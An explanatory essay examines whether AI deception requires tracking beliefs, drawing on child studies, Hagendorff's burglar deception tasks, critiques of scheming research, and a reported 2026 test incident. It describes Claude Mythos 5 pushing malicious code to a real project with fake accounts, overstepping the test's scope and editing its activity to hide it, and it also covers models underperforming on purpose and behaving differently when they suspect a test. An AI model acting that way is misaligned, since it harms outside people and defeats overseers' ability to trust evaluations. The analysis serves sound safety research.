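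A chatbot trained to deny one fault in a product may never mislead anyone about anything else, while a system that works out what people believe could invent a new lie when the old one stops working. This difference matters mainly for predicting what a system will do next, since the person who buys the faulty product loses the same amount of money either way.

### Children who learn to lie

Studies of children provide some evidence for the second step. Two meta-analyses published in 2021, one by Jennifer Lee and Kana Imuta and the other by Liyang Sai and colleagues, found that children with better theory of mind lied more, but the correlation was small, at roughly 0.2.

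A correlation of that size is compatible with very different relations between the two. Suppose that 100 children pass a theory-of-mind test and 100 fail it:

| Invented case | Liars among the 100 who pass | Liars among the 100 who fail | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind makes lying more likely | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Nobody can lie without theory of mind | 8 | 0 | 0.20 |

The argument therefore depends on how many of the children who fail also lie. Some probably do, since Michael Lewis and colleagues reported in 1989 that some three-year-olds denied having peeked at a forbidden toy, and most children of that age fail the Maxi task. But some of those children may understand beliefs and fail the task for other reasons. Others may say "no" because it has kept them out of trouble before, without considering what the adult believes, which is not deception by the strict definition.

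A correlation could also arise because older or more talkative children do better at both. Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). They selected about 40 three-year-olds who did not lie in a hiding game, even though misleading the experimenter would have won them a treat. Some then practised tasks about beliefs and other mental states, and the rest practised tasks about physical concepts. The first group began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and significantly more than the second group did. The effect lasted for more than a month.

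This is better evidence than the correlation, though it comes from one small study and one game. It suggests that a child can become able to lie by learning about beliefs. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, language models learn from text full of the schemes people use to deceive each other, and may be able to copy and adapt them. A three-year-old has come across far fewer of these schemes. The link between theory of mind and lying may therefore not hold in models, even if it is causal in children.

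### The burglar and the two rooms

Hagendorff tested the link between tracking beliefs and deceiving in ten models in July 2023. Half the tasks were about false beliefs. In one, the model plays a character in a house with a visitor who wants to see an extremely expensive item. That item is in one room and a cheap object is in the other, and only the character knows which is which. The character points to the room with the cheap object, and the model must say where the visitor will look. In another task, the character sticks a label naming the expensive item on the wrong one of two boxes.

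The other half adapted these stories to require a decision. The visitor is now a burglar who asks where the item is, and you want to stop the theft. You have to choose which room to point to or which box to label.

Each task also had a harder version. In the false-belief tasks, someone has warned the visitor that you plan a trick, so the visitor should look in the other place. In the deception tasks, a friend tells you that the burglar expects a trick, so you should point to the room that holds the item, because the burglar will avoid it. GPT-4 wrote 120 variants of each task, and Hagendorff presented each variant with the options in both orders, for a total of 1,920 tasks.

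The last column shows what a model would score if it always named the place with the cheap object.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | "Cheap place" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, pointing | 98.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| False belief, label | 83.3% | 97.5% | 100% |
| False belief, pointing, visitor warned | 85.8% | 95.4% | 0% |
| False belief, label, visitor warned | 93.8% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Deception, pointing | 89.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
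| Deception, label | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Deception, pointing, burglar expects a trick | 5.8% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Deception, label, burglar expects a trick | 3.3% | 62.1% | 0% |

Older models did much worse on the two simpler deception tasks. GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive answer 49.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 did so 62.7% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Hagendorff concluded that the ability to deceive had emerged in the newest models, at least in simple cases.

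### One rule for both sets of tasks

In all four of the simpler tasks, the right answer is the place with the cheap object. A model that always named that place would get full marks for both understanding false beliefs and deceiving, so agreement between the two scores is weak evidence of a shared ability.

Neither model always followed this rule, because both did well on the harder tasks when someone had warned the visitor. But on the deception tasks, the rule predicts nearly all of ChatGPT's answers in all four rows and most of GPT-4's answers about pointing. Hagendorff suggests that the models often lost track of which item was where. That may explain some of the errors, but a model that had lost track of the locations would be right about half the time. Where they scored 3% to 12%, the models nearly always gave the answer that would have fooled an unsuspecting burglar.

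Across the ten models, success on the simpler false-belief tasks correlated with success on the matching deception tasks, at 0.61 for pointing and 0.67 for labels. Hagendorff advises caution because there were only ten models. The approximate 95% confidence interval for each correlation runs from about zero to 0.9. Many of the models also came from one company, and the newer ones were better at most things, so their scores in French and arithmetic would probably have correlated as well.

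The false-belief tasks had no true-belief controls, in which "you" point to the correct room and the visitor should go there. The deception tasks needed a different control, in which the burglar has already looked into both rooms, so pointing to the wrong one would achieve nothing. A model that tracks the burglar's beliefs should account for this, while one that has learned to send burglars the wrong way would still name the room with the cheap item.

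In one comparison that did work as a control, Hagendorff replaced the burglar with an ordinary visitor and removed the goal of preventing a theft. GPT-4 then pointed to the wrong room in 0.4% of cases, compared with 98.3% for the burglar, so its answer clearly depended on the situation. The result was less clear in the label task, where GPT-4 still mislabelled the box 22.9% of the time and ChatGPT 35.8%. Hagendorff calls this a "slight misalignment", but it could equally be a mistake about which box held what, and no control question tested for that.

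The task also asked models to choose between two rooms, one of which was the lie, so they did not have to generate the lie themselves. It offered no third option, such as saying nothing. The lie would mislead a burglar, which most people would think right. ChatGPT usually responded to the pointing task by declining to help with anything illegal, so Hagendorff had to dictate the opening words of its answer to get a choice. Hagendorff acknowledges that the study cannot show how inclined models are to deceive in general.

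A last experiment tried to change that inclination. Before the version with the ordinary visitor, the models read a passage that encouraged them to imagine rivals and unethical strategies. The share of deceptive answers then rose:

| Task | Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | ChatGPT | 9.2% | 53.3% |
| Label | ChatGPT | 35.8% | 49.2% |
| Pointing | GPT-4 | 0.4% | 59.6% |
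| Label | GPT-4 | 22.9% | 90.8% |

Only the last figure is far from 50%. With 240 answers per figure, neither of ChatGPT's scores differs significantly from chance, so the passage may have confused ChatGPT more than it made it deceptive. GPT-4's result with the label is harder to explain as confusion.

Other researchers have since tested models in games of bluff. Keller and Eisenmann describe a game in which players have to identify a killer. Killers run by GPT-4 escaped more often than those run by smaller models. In the party game Werewolf, a system built on GPT-4 won as often as people did when playing the deceptive role. The exchanges in these games were longer and less predictable than the burglar tasks, and some of the people and models involved were misled, but the rules of such games instruct the player to lie.

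### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues consider broader claims that AI systems have begun "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and the recordings showed that his trainers had been prompting him without realising it, much as Clever Hans's questioners had.

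The paper makes four criticisms of scheming research:

- *It relies on anecdotes.* In a well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. Street cites this as a case of a model causing a false belief to achieve a goal. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a researcher suggested the hiring site and operated it for the model, and that nobody outside can check what other hints the model received.
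- *It lacks hypotheses and controls.* In one study, models scored badly on tests of dangerous knowledge after researchers had told them to. The result fits the unremarkable hypothesis that models follow instructions.
- *It lacks a clear theory.* Researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming. If a model has two conflicting instructions and wavers between them, it sounds sinister when one is to shut itself down and harmless when both are about desserts.
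- *It overinterprets results.* Models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test. Some researchers describe this as knowing that they are being tested, although sorting other people's transcripts is a different task.

They name Hagendorff's study as an example of good practice because its statistics are careful and it passed peer review. The study reports how often each answer occurred, which meets the first criticism. But its statistics cannot make up for the missing controls, and the second criticism partly applies to it.

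Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate several objections. To the objection that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is a catastrophe, they reply that a single event may be an accident, just as a tennis player who calls one good serve "out" may have misjudged it. They concede the objection that AI improves every few months, while apes stayed the same, so running every possible control could delay a warning too long.

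The third criticism has the most bearing on false beliefs. If a deceiver must privately hold an accurate record of the facts, researchers need a way to find that record, and probes offer one. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by Bürger and colleagues (2024) in which a probe on the activations of Llama 3 8B could tell true statements from lies with 94% accuracy. If the same model stated a falsehood, such a probe might show that it had the correct information at the time. This would meet the condition about the facts, but it would not show whether the model had any record of what its listener believed.

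### Capability and propensity

Much of this dispute is about the difference between capability (what a system can do) and propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). A model that lies only when told to has the capability to deceive, while one that lies to finish a task without being told to lie also shows a propensity to deceive.

The burglar tasks mostly measure capability, because they give the model a goal that requires deceit. The UK AI Security Institute says that tests of propensity must determine whether models "actually will misbehave when they have opportunities to do so", which it calls a much harder scientific problem.

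Summerfield and colleagues accept that capability is itself a risk but consider it a different order of risk, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. Their argument depends on the model complying.

### Fake accounts in a security test

In July 2026, the institute found that models it was testing for hacking skills had acted against real people outside the test. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

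In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but treats the incident as serious. Anthropic also treats it as serious, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

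Nobody had told Mythos 5 to create fake accounts, so this incident, unlike the burglar tasks, is evidence of propensity. It was deception by the functional definition, because the accounts gave a false impression that helped the model pursue its task. The strict definition is harder to apply, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the test. When Axios reported the incident in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not yet sure how far the model had taken the situation to be fictional.

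In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of the work so far with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

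With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every observed run. With a section also added under a heading that told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Developers would usually put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have had more effect, but the three runs still count against the assumption that a capable model will follow instructions.

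Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap resembles the one between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them. It also makes it hard to apply the condition that a deceiver privately knows the facts. The model answered accurately when questioned, but while working on the task it often stated in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, or did not mention harm at all.

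The reasons it gave for that conclusion were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and think training that rewards completed tasks may cause it, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

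The investigation avoids some of the faults that the institute's staff had criticised a year earlier. It began with a single striking episode, but the team then ran 100 varied scenarios on eight models and reported how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the test. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in at most 8%. More than one company's model used fake identities. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also used them to deceive developers.

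### Does this conduct require belief tracking?

Someone who sets up fake accounts presumably wants the maintainer to believe that several independent people support a change. A model could set up the same kind of accounts with no record of what this maintainer believes. Security reports and news articles describe such attacks, and a model trained on them could reproduce the usual steps in order.

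Editing the earlier activity came after a challenge, so it looks more like a response to another person's state of mind. But hiding evidence after an accusation is also part of the script. Neither act requires belief tracking, although either could involve it.

The two explanations differ when the usual step would no longer work. The institute's method would suit this test, because researchers could alter what the maintainer has seen and leave everything else in the summary the same. Suppose that the model has posted a suspicious comment:

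| What the maintainer has done | A model following a script | A model tracking the maintainer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet read the comment | Edits it | Edits it |
| Read the comment and quoted it in a reply | Edits it | Explains it, because an edit would look worse |

Only the condition in the second row distinguishes between the explanations, just as only one of the two conditions does with a true-belief control. Researchers would need many such pairs of conditions, with different kinds of evidence and closely matched wording.

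Which explanation is right may not matter to the maintainer, because a scripted attack can succeed. But it matters for defence, because a script tends to fail when the victim does something unusual, and monitors can learn to recognise the script. A model that adapted to what each person believed would be harder to catch.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's later models behaved better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts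 to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *u* its rate of misconduct when it does not suspect one, and *v* its rate when it does. The rate that researchers observe is

(1 − *s*) × *u* + *s* × *v*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, researchers will see misbehavior in 19.6% of all runs. If its successor has the same two tendencies but suspects a test in 95% of runs, they will see misbehavior in 1% of all runs. The successor would look almost 20 times safer but would behave no better in a situation it believed was real.

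A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs, its true rate of misconduct is probably below 1%. But if it suspected a test in 285 of them, only the other 15 show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and no misconduct in 15 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 18%.

A different suspicion, that the environment is simulated, can distort results in the other direction, because a model may then do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. But Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and the institute recommends that testers take bad conduct seriously even when a model says that its environment is a simulation.

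Researchers mostly detect suspicion by reading what a model writes as it reasons, and this record may be incomplete. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of cases. It may have worked this out only because it was asked, or it may have had the information all along without writing it down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

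Recognising a test is not in itself evidence of theory of mind. A model might associate certain features of a task with tests, as an email filter associates certain phrases with spam, without representing what the testers believe or want.

### Passed and failed tests

Passing a false-belief test does not establish that a model tracks beliefs, the component of deception that the argument needs, because the model may have answered by following a rule. If a model does track beliefs, that ability is as useful for explaining as for lying, so it does not predict which of the two the model will do.

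Failing a belief-tracking test is weak evidence that a system won't deceive people. The fake accounts and the robot hand show that a system can mislead people without needing to track their beliefs. A test can also miss an ability the system has, as the failed infant replications may have done. In the matched persuasion tasks, GPT-5 did worst of the four leading models at answering questions about beliefs and best at bringing those beliefs about.

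A model can score badly because it has read what will happen if it scores well. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study of a model whose stated goal was to advance mathematics. It did worse on a mathematics test after reading that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The score understated what the model could do, whether this was scheming or a kind of obedience.

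Hagendorff's hardest pointing task shows that a small change to the prompt can largely remove a reassuring failure to deceive. When the burglar expected a trick, GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer only 11.7% of the time. Hagendorff then told it, in one added sentence, to think step by step about what everyone in the story intended, believed and knew, and the figure rose to 70%.
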